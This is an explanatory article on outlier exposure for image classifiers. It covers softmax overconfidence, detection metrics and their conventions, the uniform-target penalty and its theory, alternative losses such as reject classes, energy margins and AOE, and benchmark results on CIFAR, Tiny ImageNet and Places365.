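# Outlier exposure with large auxiliary sets of real images

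## What is outlier exposure, and what problem does it address?

Outlier exposure is a method of training image classifiers to give low confidence to images that show none of the classes they can recognise. The network learns its normal task from labelled images. It also trains on a large pool of unrelated real images without labels, where a penalty pushes its output toward the same probability for every class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and tried it on both images and text. Their main pool of images was 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection that its creators have since withdrawn. The method assumes that a network that gives even predictions on the pool will also give them on unfamiliar kinds of images that the pool does not contain.

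### Softmax confidence

A classifier's known classes are the classes in its labelled training data. If there are K of them, the network ends in K numbers called logits, one per class, and each can take any real value. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 increases the probability of its class to about 0.98.

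Softmax has no output for "none of these", so a network that knows only cats, dogs and horses must still divide a probability of 1 among those three classes when the picture shows a teapot. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, make this point about any system that relies on softmax alone. The least confident prediction possible is uniform, with probability 1/K for each of K classes, so the top probability from a ten-class network is never below 10%.

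A uniform prediction would be a sensible response to the teapot, but ordinary training does nothing to encourage one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the labelled images. Those images all show known classes, so the loss does not depend on the network's outputs for anything else, which are a side effect of learning to classify the known ones.

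Classifiers are often highly confident about inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. A second cause is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall size. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its top probability was 0.99 for a photographed house number and 1.0 for an image of the kind it was trained on. The softmax denominators were far apart (their logarithms were 7.11 and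 11.19), but the division removes that difference. Liu and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the problem, and the average case is milder. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a similar network gave photographs of scenes a mean top probability of 72%.

### The detection task

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's labelled training data. An image from outside that distribution is an outlier, or out-of-distribution input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined "out-of-distribution". Their benchmark paper, *OpenOOD v1.5*, defines a distribution as out-of-distribution if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the in-distribution data have practically none. Their experiments use labels instead, so a car is an outlier for an animal classifier, but a blurred dog is in-distribution for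 a classifier with a dog class. They also separate near outliers, which closely resemble the known classes, from far outliers, which clearly do not.

The standard detector comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel and needs no retraining. It uses the maximum softmax probability, the highest of the K class probabilities, as the network's confidence, and flags an image as an outlier when that confidence falls below a threshold. This can work even if the probabilities are unreliable, as long as outliers tend to score lower than in-distribution images, and even the scenes at 72% mostly did. Outlier exposure can keep this detector and change the network to widen the gap between the two groups' scores.

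The experiment uses two sets of outliers. The auxiliary set is the pool of real images used as outliers during training, and the test outliers are datasets that researchers use only to measure detection. The two sets must be separate because nobody deploying a classifier knows in advance what strange inputs it will meet, and detecting outliers from the training pool would be much easier than detecting unfamiliar ones.

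A handful of public datasets recur throughout this work:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 is the same size and format with 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10, though some come close (it has a "pickup truck" class).
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed digits from 0 to 9, also 32 pixels square.
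- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the large database of labelled photographs, at 64 pixels square.
- Places365 has about 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories.
- LSUN is another scene collection, with ten kinds of scene in its test set.
- Textures holds pictures of textural patterns.

The same dataset can supply the known classes in one experiment and the test outliers in another, as SVHN does. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near outliers, and SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far ones.

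### Three metrics and two conventions

Suppose a test contains five in-distribution images and two outliers. The network gives the in-distribution images confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.35, and the outliers 0.90 and 0.60. The image at 0.35 might be a badly lit photograph of a known class. A lower confidence gives a higher outlier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution image. Random guessing gives 50%. In the example, each of the two outliers has lower confidence than four of the five in-distribution images, so eight of the ten pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 80%.

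FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, and in this example it depends heavily on which class counts as positive. If outliers are the positives, the detector has to catch both, since catching one would be only 50%. The threshold then sits just above 0.90, which also flags the in-distribution image at 0.35, so FPR95 is one in five, or 20%. If in-distribution images are the positives, the detector has to accept all five. The threshold drops to 0.35 and the detector accepts both outliers too, so FPR95 is 100%.

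AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on which class is treated as positive. Precision is the share of the images picked out so far that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that have been picked out. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each positive in the ranking. With outliers as positives, the precision is 1/2 at the first outlier and 2/3 at the next, for an average of 58%. With in-distribution images as positives, the ranking starts from the most confident image. The precision is then 1 at each of the first four positives and 5/7 at the last, for an average of 94%.

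| Metric | Outliers positive | In-distribution positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 80% | 80% |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 20% | 100% |
| AUPR (higher is better) | 58% | 94% |

These are the same seven scores throughout.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) treat outliers as the positive class and test with one outlier for every five in-distribution images. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives, so chance in their tables is about 17%. It would be about 83% if in-distribution images were the positives. Zhang and colleagues also treat outliers as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) had already treated in-distribution images as positive, and many later papers do the same, including Liu and colleagues' work and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical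 Features* (2022). An FPR95 of 10% in Hendrycks and colleagues' work means that 10% of in-distribution images are wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, whereas in Liu and colleagues' work it means that 10% of outliers are missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

Published results for the plain maximum softmax probability detector show how large the effect is. Both groups trained a Wide ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.3%, FPR95 of 34.9% and AUPR of 59.2%. Liu and colleagues report 90.9%, 51.0% and 97.9%. They also used different test outliers, so the convention does not explain the whole gap, but AUROC, which is the same under either convention, differs by only 1.6 points. FPR95 and AUPR can be safely compared within a paper, but seldom between papers.

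### Where the idea came from

Training on examples of "none of the above" is much older than the name outlier exposure. Salehi, Mirzaei, Hendrycks and colleagues remark in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that several fields treated much the same idea as new, under names such as "background modeling". Dhamija and colleagues trace reject and background classes back decades. Object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, have long included an extra output for regions that contain nothing of interest.

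Dhamija and colleagues call the classes these training examples come from "known unknowns" and the classes that appear only at test time "unknown unknowns". They object to the extra output because it forces all unfamiliar inputs into one region of the network's internal representation, even inputs that resemble a known class. Their alternative keeps the K outputs and pushes predictions on the known unknowns toward uniform, which is essentially the outlier exposure penalty.

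The first test of the uniform penalty used a network for handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the known unknowns and characters from the Devanagari script as the test. At a threshold that let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, the ordinary network accepted and correctly classified 8% of the digits. A background class raised this to 75%, and the uniform penalty raised it to 96%. The results were weaker with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and half of CIFAR-100's class groups as the known unknowns. The penalty raised the corresponding figure from 23% to 35% on the other half of CIFAR-100, about the same as with a background class, but lowered it from 46% to 43% on SVHN. Training on letters helped the digit network reject CIFAR images, but training on CIFAR images did not help it reject letters.

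A year earlier, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had used a penalty that pushes a classifier toward uniform predictions on generated images. They had to find a source of outliers. Liang and colleagues had dismissed training on outliers partly because the possible outliers are "infinitely many". Lee and colleagues agreed that no sample could cover them all, but argued that outliers close to the known classes would have most of the effect. In a two-dimensional toy problem, 100 outlier points scattered over a wide square left the classifier overconfident near the known classes, while 100 points from a smaller square around those classes confined its confidence to the regions they occupy. For images, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second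 network, to produce pictures at the edge of the known classes.

Lee and colleagues also tried real images as training outliers, one dataset at a time, with mixed results. They measured the share of outliers detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. When an SVHN classifier was trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers, its detection of LSUN scenes, which were not used in training, rose from 46% to 100%. With the roles swapped, the CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of SVHN images rose from 14% to 99.8%, but its detection of LSUN scenes fell from 14% to 10.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to SVHN's house numbers not covering the variety of the other outliers. With the GAN, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected 39% of LSUN scenes.

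Hendrycks and colleagues kept the penalty but used a very large and varied set of real photographs as outliers instead of generated images or one narrow dataset. They removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets to keep the set separate from the test outliers. The Lee and Liang groups had both set their parameters using sample images from each outlier dataset they reported results on. Hendrycks and colleagues instead chose the penalty's weight using separate validation outliers, such as random noise and scrambled or colour-inverted training images, and used one network for all the test outliers.

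Under those rules the GAN lost most of its advantage. With Lee and colleagues' published code on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% for ordinary training and 89.6% for training with the GAN. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on the pool of real images raised it to 97.2%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the GAN, which ran on default settings, whereas its designers had tuned it separately for each kind of outlier. But that tuning requires samples of the outliers in advance, which a classifier in use would not have.

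## How does training toward uniform predictions work?

Outlier exposure adds one term to the ordinary training loss. Let $f_j(x)$ be the softmax probability that the network gives to class j for an image x, which leaves the letter p free for true probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log f_j(x)\Big]$$

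The left term is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over labelled images with correct class y. The right term is the penalty, which is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, averaged over the auxiliary set, and λ sets its weight. Auxiliary images need no labels because they all have the same target, 1/K for every class. If some known classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target, but the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

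### The push on each logit

Suppose a ten-class network receives a photograph of a teapot from the auxiliary set, and its logits are 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. It assigns a probability of 0.943 to the top class and about 0.006 to each of the others. The penalty is 4.56, while a uniform prediction would give the minimum, log 10, or 2.30. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the other nine classes, because the negative logarithm of the probability is 5.06 for each of them and only 0.06 for the top class.

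Substituting the softmax formula turns the penalty into

$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

and its derivative with respect to logit $z_j$ is $f_j(x) - 1/K$. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it lowers the logit of any class with more than 1/K of the probability and raises the others. In the teapot example the derivative is 0.843 for the favoured class and −0.094 for each of the rest. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would bring them to 4.16 and 0.09, and the confidence would drop to 0.866. Real training changes the network's weights, which all images share, so a step on one image also shifts the predictions for others.

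The penalty's derivatives with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so the penalty acts on the gaps between logits and not on their average. A different loss, described below, makes use of this.

Papers often describe the penalty as maximising the entropy of the prediction. The two objectives have the same optimum but different gradients. If the favoured logit were 10 instead of 5, the derivative of the penalty for that logit would be 0.90, while the derivative of the negative entropy would be 0.004. A network that maximised entropy would therefore learn very little from the auxiliary images it got most wrong.

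### What the confidence measures after training

Imagine a network flexible enough to give any prediction for any image, trained until it reaches the lowest possible loss. Let $p_{in}(x)$ and $p_{aux}(x)$ be the densities of image x in the labelled data and the auxiliary set, which measure how common such images are in each. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that an in-distribution image x belongs to class y. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each image, in which the network has to minimise

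$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Big[p_{in}(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{aux}(x)}{K}\Big]\log f_y(x)$$

This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms of probabilities that must add up to 1. The minimum is where each probability is proportional to its weight:

$$f_y(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,p(y|x) + \lambda\,p_{aux}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\,p_{aux}(x)}$$

If x clearly belongs to one class, the confidence depends only on the ratio of the two densities. With ten classes and λ = 0.5 it takes these values:

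| Density in the labelled data ÷ density in the auxiliary set | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 |

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the general result in a slightly different form. Suppose someone mixes labelled and auxiliary images in the ratio 1 to λ, and let $p(in|x)$ be the probability that image x came from the labelled side. The optimal prediction is then

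$$f_y(x) = p(in|x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{1 - p(in|x)}{K}$$

A classifier trained with outlier exposure also learns to tell in-distribution images from outliers, and its output combines that distinction with its ordinary class predictions. Changing λ has the same effect as changing the proportions of the two kinds of images in training. For images that clearly belong to one class, this raises or lowers every confidence without changing their ranking, so λ would matter little to detection in an ideal network. A real network has limited capacity and training time, and λ also determines how the network divides these between classification and detection.

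The comparison with a pool of real images is important because a low density $p_{in}(x)$ alone is an unreliable sign that an image is an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking images by $p_{in}(x)$ is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the labelled data from uniform noise. Distinguishing photographs of cats from noise is little help in distinguishing them from photographs of teapots. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, a generative model that estimates the density of an image. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave SVHN house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%, far below chance. They then fine-tuned it with a version of outlier exposure that encourages a margin between the log-densities of labelled and auxiliary images, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

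The optimal confidence also combines doubt about an image's class with doubt about whether the image is in-distribution. With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, an image that could equally be a cat or a dog gets a confidence of 0.48 if it is ten times as common in the labelled data as in the pool. An image that clearly shows one class gets the same confidence if it is about 2.7 times as common in the pool as in the labelled data. A detector that thresholds confidence treats the two alike, although the ambiguous image is much more likely to be in-distribution. If the aim were only to separate labelled images from images like those in the pool, $p(in|x)$ alone would be the best possible score.

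The theory has a larger gap for images that neither source contains. Both densities are zero there, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Such images contribute nothing to the loss, and the prediction for them depends on how the network extrapolates. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an auxiliary distribution that covers every possible input. But almost every possible grid of pixels looks like noise, and their own result on densities shows that a network learns little from comparison with noise. A pool of photographs leaves much of the input space uncovered, so the method relies on the network extending its low confidence to inputs that the pool lacks.

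Training on one kind of outlier sometimes helps a network detect other kinds. An SVHN classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues exposed to natural photographs also learned to flag emojis. When they instead used noisy copies of the training images as outliers, the network memorised the look of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. The formula cannot be used to predict which of these will happen. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that it describes a limit that training may approach infinitely slowly, and that each method can bring its own biases, so they test their theory by experiment.

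### The original recipe

Hendrycks and colleagues used Wide ResNet 40-2, a network with 40 layers and twice the standard width, for most of their image experiments. They first trained it without the penalty for 100 epochs, or passes through the labelled data, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. They then fine-tuned the whole network with the penalty for 10 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.001. For Places365, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for five epochs, with 512 auxiliary images in each step.

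Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight on the penalty, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on using validation outliers, most of which were corrupted training images, and required that the penalty barely affect classification accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues later used λ = 1 and found it a sound choice when they tested other values.

Fine-tuning used only around 1% of the auxiliary dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Each epoch was one pass through the 50,000 labelled images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues, who copied the schedule, report that each auxiliary batch was twice the size of the labelled one. Ten epochs therefore used about a million auxiliary images, a little over 1% of the dataset.

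Training with the penalty from the beginning seems to work better than adding it through fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.94% for the ordinary network, 9.50% after fine-tuning and 6.15% for a network trained from scratch with outlier exposure. They used fine-tuning in their main experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. The 6.15% may be wrong. The same paragraph of their paper also gives 9.50% and 6.15% as calibration errors, which measure something else, so one of the pairs is probably a copying mistake. The 9.50% appears again as an FPR95 in the paper's main results, but the 6.15% appears nowhere else.

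### Choosing the score

Detecting outliers requires a rule that turns the trained network's K probabilities into one score. The default score is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which is the quantity that the penalty minimises on auxiliary images. A low value means that the prediction is close to uniform, so the image is likely an outlier. This score needs no further training, and it gave a lower FPR95 than the default on all four sets of known classes that they compared.

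| Known classes | FPR95, maximum probability | FPR95, cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.50% | 9.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.50% | 33.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.99% | 7.45% |
| Places365 | 28.21% | 19.58% |

The two images with a confidence of 0.48 show why. The one that could be a cat or a dog has two probabilities of 0.48 and eight of about 0.005, so its cross-entropy to uniform is 4.42. The one that is more common in the pool has one probability of 0.48 and nine of about 0.058, so its cross-entropy is 2.64, close to the uniform minimum of 2.30. The maximum probability doesn't reflect this difference, which comes from the small probabilities, because an ideal network gives a class that clearly doesn't fit an image only the probability that results from the penalty.

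Hendrycks and colleagues found the largest gains on datasets with many classes. For the 200-class Tiny ImageNet network, the new score raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. With only ten classes, it improved FPR95 by about half a point. This may be why the simpler score remained standard in later comparisons, many of which use CIFAR-10.

### A reject class or an energy margin instead

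Training toward uniform predictions is one of several ways to use the auxiliary images. The most obvious alternative is to add a reject class, an extra output for "none of these", and use every auxiliary image as a training example for it. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less competitive but give no figures. A classifier with an independent yes-or-no output for each class came closer to the standard classifier, with an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 97.1% after outlier exposure, compared with 97.8%.

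Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why the gap should be small. At the optimum, the reject class has probability $1 - p(in|x)$, and each known class has probability $p(in|x)\,p(y|x)$. A network with a reject class and a network trained with uniform targets therefore both estimate the in-or-out probability $p(in|x)$ and the class probabilities $p(y|x)$. The main difference is how the detector combines them. It can use $p(in|x)$ alone, or it can use the highest probability among the known classes, which is low if either $p(in|x)$ or the highest $p(y|x)$ is low.

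An energy margin keeps K outputs and stores the in-or-out probability elsewhere. Liu and colleagues, whose work on overconfident softmax outputs came up earlier, define the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

which is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy. Their fine-tuning keeps the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images and adds a squared penalty when an in-distribution image has an energy above a level $m_{in}$, or an auxiliary image has an energy below a higher level $m_{out}$. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the optimal energy is

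$$E(x) = m_{out} - p(in|x)\,(m_{out} - m_{in})$$

With levels of −20 and −5, for example, an image with $p(in|x) = 0.5$ would have an energy of −12.5. The class probabilities at this optimum are those of an ordinary classifier. In theory, then, the energy margin separates two kinds of doubt that uniform targets mix, because the average level of the logits reflects doubt about whether the image is in-distribution, while the gaps between them reflect doubt about its class.

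Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods on Wide ResNets under matched training conditions. They used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the auxiliary set, because 80 Million Tiny Images was no longer available from its creators. They included a network with a separate in-or-out output that shares all its earlier layers with the classifier. Their FPR95 treats in-distribution images as the positive class, and these are averages over several sets of test outliers:

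| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum probability | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Uniform targets | Maximum probability | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Reject class | In-or-out probability | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Reject class | Highest known-class probability | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| Energy margin | Energy | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Separate in-or-out output | In-or-out × top class probability | 16.0% | 33.0% |

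No method is best on both. All of them do much better than ordinary training, and the choice among them changes the average by at most five points. Over five combinations of known classes and pools, uniform targets, the reject class and the in-or-out output all scored between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training.

The choice of score matters more on individual datasets. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the in-or-out probability from the reject class wrongly accepted 2.4% of SVHN images and 72% of CIFAR-100 images. The same network's highest known-class probability wrongly accepted 7.5% and 55%. This second score also reflects the classifier's doubts about the class, which helped on the near outliers in CIFAR-100 and hurt on the house numbers in SVHN. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability, from a reject-class network or the equivalent product,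 as the safest option when the outliers are unknown. They also warn that outlier exposure's score can fail to separate in-distribution images from outliers. In the extreme case, under the formula for the optimal prediction, an in-distribution image that fits all K classes equally well gets a confidence of exactly 1/K, the same as a complete outlier.

These experiments also suggest that part of the benefit comes from what the network's shared layers learn. In the network with a separate in-or-out output, the classifier outputs train only on labelled images, with ordinary cross-entropy. Yet on CIFAR-10 their maximum probability alone had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, against 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal (67.2% and 67.6%), but sharing layers still helped when the classifier and in-or-out outputs were combined, giving 33.1% against 41.9% when they came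 from separately trained networks.

Another set of experiments suggests that uniform targets and energy margins work about equally well. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Wide ResNets with each method, using a cleaned subset of 300,000 Tiny Images. Uniform targets gave an FPR95 of 6.2% on CIFAR-10 and 42.1% on CIFAR-100, while the energy margin gave 5.9% and 48.9%. On a shrunken version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the energy margin did better, with 31.3% against 39.7%.

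Tamang and colleagues keep the uniform penalty and add a second one, which applies when the gap in confidence between labelled and auxiliary images in the same batch is too small. With a fixed margin of 0.5, this lowered FPR95 from 6.2% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.1% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100. A variant with a tuned margin reached 37.5% on CIFAR-100, but they tuned it using results on the test outliers, so the comparison isn't fair.

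The published formula for the new penalty is also puzzling. It sums the squared gaps over all 128 × 128 pairs in a batch but divides by only 128. As written, the penalty would drop to zero once average confidence was about six percentage points higher on labelled images than on auxiliary ones, a gap that a network already trained with uniform targets should normally have. Either the experiments used a different normalisation or something else accounts for the gain.

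### Are uniform targets too uniform?

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question the uniform target itself in *AOE*. They point out that outliers differ in how much they resemble the known classes. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than like a cat, and a uniform target discards this information. They call the result over-softening and argue that it shrinks the margin, which they define as the difference in average confidence between in-distribution images and outliers.

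Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) builds the target from the network's own prediction. It divides the logits for an auxiliary image by a temperature T greater than 1 and applies softmax, which flattens the prediction. For the teapot with logits of 5 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 0.575 for the favoured class and 0.047 for each of the others. The derivative that pushes the top logit down is then 0.37, compared with 0.84 for a uniform target.

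The network learns T during training, within a range from 1 to 10. One term of the loss pulls the flattened prediction toward uniform, and another pulls the actual prediction toward the flattened one. Wan and colleagues update T and the network's weights either jointly or alternately. T is not used after training, so detection takes the same amount of computation as before.

The theory behind AOE is weaker than Wan and colleagues suggest. They first prove that uniform targets shrink the differences between an outlier's logits, which is correct but is what the penalty is designed to do. They then derive an upper bound on the margin and read it as evidence that shrinking the differences too far reduces the separation. The bound depends on the average and variance of the gap between an outlier's two highest logits. Leaving aside the remainder terms, both outlier terms are subtracted, and both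 are smallest when every gap is zero, so the bound is highest there. With ten classes, an average gap of 5 for in-distribution images and no variance, the bound is 0.89 if the outliers have no gap and 0.76 if their average gap is 1. The uniform prediction is therefore the best one by this measure, as it must be, because no prediction can have a confidence below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

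A further theorem concerns the distance between the target and the "true" relationship of an outlier to the known classes. The proof substitutes the network's own softmax output, plus a little noise, for that true relationship. A flattened copy of a prediction is naturally closer to the prediction than a uniform distribution is, but this does not show that the prediction was right about the outlier. The formula for the best temperature also has a problem, since it gives about 0.53 for the teapot, which would sharpen the prediction instead of softening it.

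AOE also trains toward the uniform prediction, because both terms of its loss reach zero together only when all the logits are equal. On an auxiliary image alone, it therefore has the same optimum as ordinary outlier exposure but a gentler slope toward it. The gentler slope may still help by disturbing the shared layers less or leaving more room for the features that tell trucks from cats, but only experiments can show whether it does.

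Wan and colleagues followed the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark and trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs. The auxiliary set for the CIFAR classifiers came from 597 other Tiny ImageNet classes, and the one for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, from the 800 remaining classes of the standard 1,000-class version. These are their FPR95 figures for the joint variant of AOE, with in-distribution images as the positive class:

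| Known classes | Near outliers, uniform targets | Near outliers, AOE | Far outliers, uniform targets | Far outliers, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE is ahead in every comparison, mostly by about two points. The paper's abstract reports slightly larger gains in two cases because it uses the better of the two variants for each benchmark.

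The one large improvement, on far outliers with CIFAR-100, comes mostly from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%. This accounts for 6.8 of the 8.7 points by which the average fell. AOE's results also varied most from run to run on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. With a Wide ResNet in place of ResNet-18, the average on far outliers fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%. Changing the network helped plain outlier exposure more than AOE did.

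Some of AOE's improvement seems to come from relaxing the uniform target in almost any way, not from using the relations between outliers and classes. In an ablation with CIFAR-100, Wan and colleagues replaced the uniform targets with random soft labels, which contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. FPR95 on far outliers fell from 54.8% to 50.2%, a little over half of AOE's gain, although the results with random labels varied by about four points between runs. Fixed temperatures of 4.5 and 5.5 did as well as the learned one on average but were much less stable.

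AOE's advantage on the same far outliers does not depend on the choice of score, though scoring by maximum probability could explain part of the gap. Switching to the energy score alone reduced FPR95 for plain outlier exposure from 54.8% to 50.6%, but AOE also improved under that score, to 41.1%.

Wan and colleagues state that AOE relies on auxiliary images that somewhat resemble the known classes. If the images are far from every known class, the flattened predictions are already close to uniform, so the method adds little. Wan and colleagues also found that the starting value of T significantly affects final performance, even though T follows a similar path from every starting value, settling between 1.5 and 2 before declining toward the end of training.

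## How much does detection improve on outliers the network never saw?

AOE and similar refinements change FPR95 by a few points. Adding the auxiliary images improves it by much more, but the gain depends heavily on which outliers are in the test.

### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of known classes and tested each on eight or nine sets of outliers. The networks were Wide ResNets, apart from the ResNet-18 for Places365. The pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images are too small for Tiny ImageNet and Places365, so the auxiliary set for those two was ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, minus the images of the standard 1,000-class version. The figures are averages over ten runs, with maximum softmax probability as the score and outliers as the positive class:

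| Known classes | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Across all five classifiers, FPR95 fell on 40 of the 41 pairs of known classes and test outliers.

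The averages mix very different kinds of outliers. Three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (where every value is −1 or 1 at random) and computer-generated blobs. The other five contain real images:

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
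| SVHN | 28.8% | 4.8% | 69.3% | 42.9% |
| Textures | 42.8% | 12.2% | 71.5% | 54.4% |
| LSUN | 38.7% | 12.1% | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Places365 | 47.5% | 17.3% | 70.4% | 49.8% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5% | 28.0% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Average of these five | 40.3% | 14.9% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The last row is a simple average of the five rows above it and does not appear in the 2018 paper. On real images, the CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 fell by about 17 points, compared with 24 points in the published average. Most of the difference comes from the synthetic sets, where it fell from 50.4% to 13.8%.

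For Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 on the five sets of real images fell from 65.3% to 3.5%. The published average of 14.0% understates how well the network handled photographs because it includes noise. FPR95 on Rademacher noise barely moved (51.7% to 49.0%), and on Gaussian noise it was still 45.4% after outlier exposure. The score caused some of this, since replacing the maximum probability with the cross-entropy to uniform fixed most of the problem with Gaussian noise.

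Outlier exposure also improved detection with networks other than Wide ResNets and scores other than the maximum probability. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated four of the experiments with an All Convolutional Network, an older and simpler design. FPR95 fell from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10, from 57.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.5% to 25.0% on Tiny ImageNet. They also tried a network with an extra output that estimates its own confidence. Training that output on the auxiliary images lowered FPR95 from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 47.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100.

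### Outliers that resemble the known classes

The gain nearly disappears in two of the 41 pairs. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images, its FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 62.1% and its AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, while its AUPR worsened from 34.3% to 32.6%. The Places365 classifier was tested on Places69, a set of photographs from 69 scene categories that are not among its 365 classes. Its FPR95 did not improve, going from 87.3% to 87.5%, so catching 95% of the new scenes would still mean flagging almost nine in ten of the familiar ones. The paper gives no run-to-run variation for these figures.

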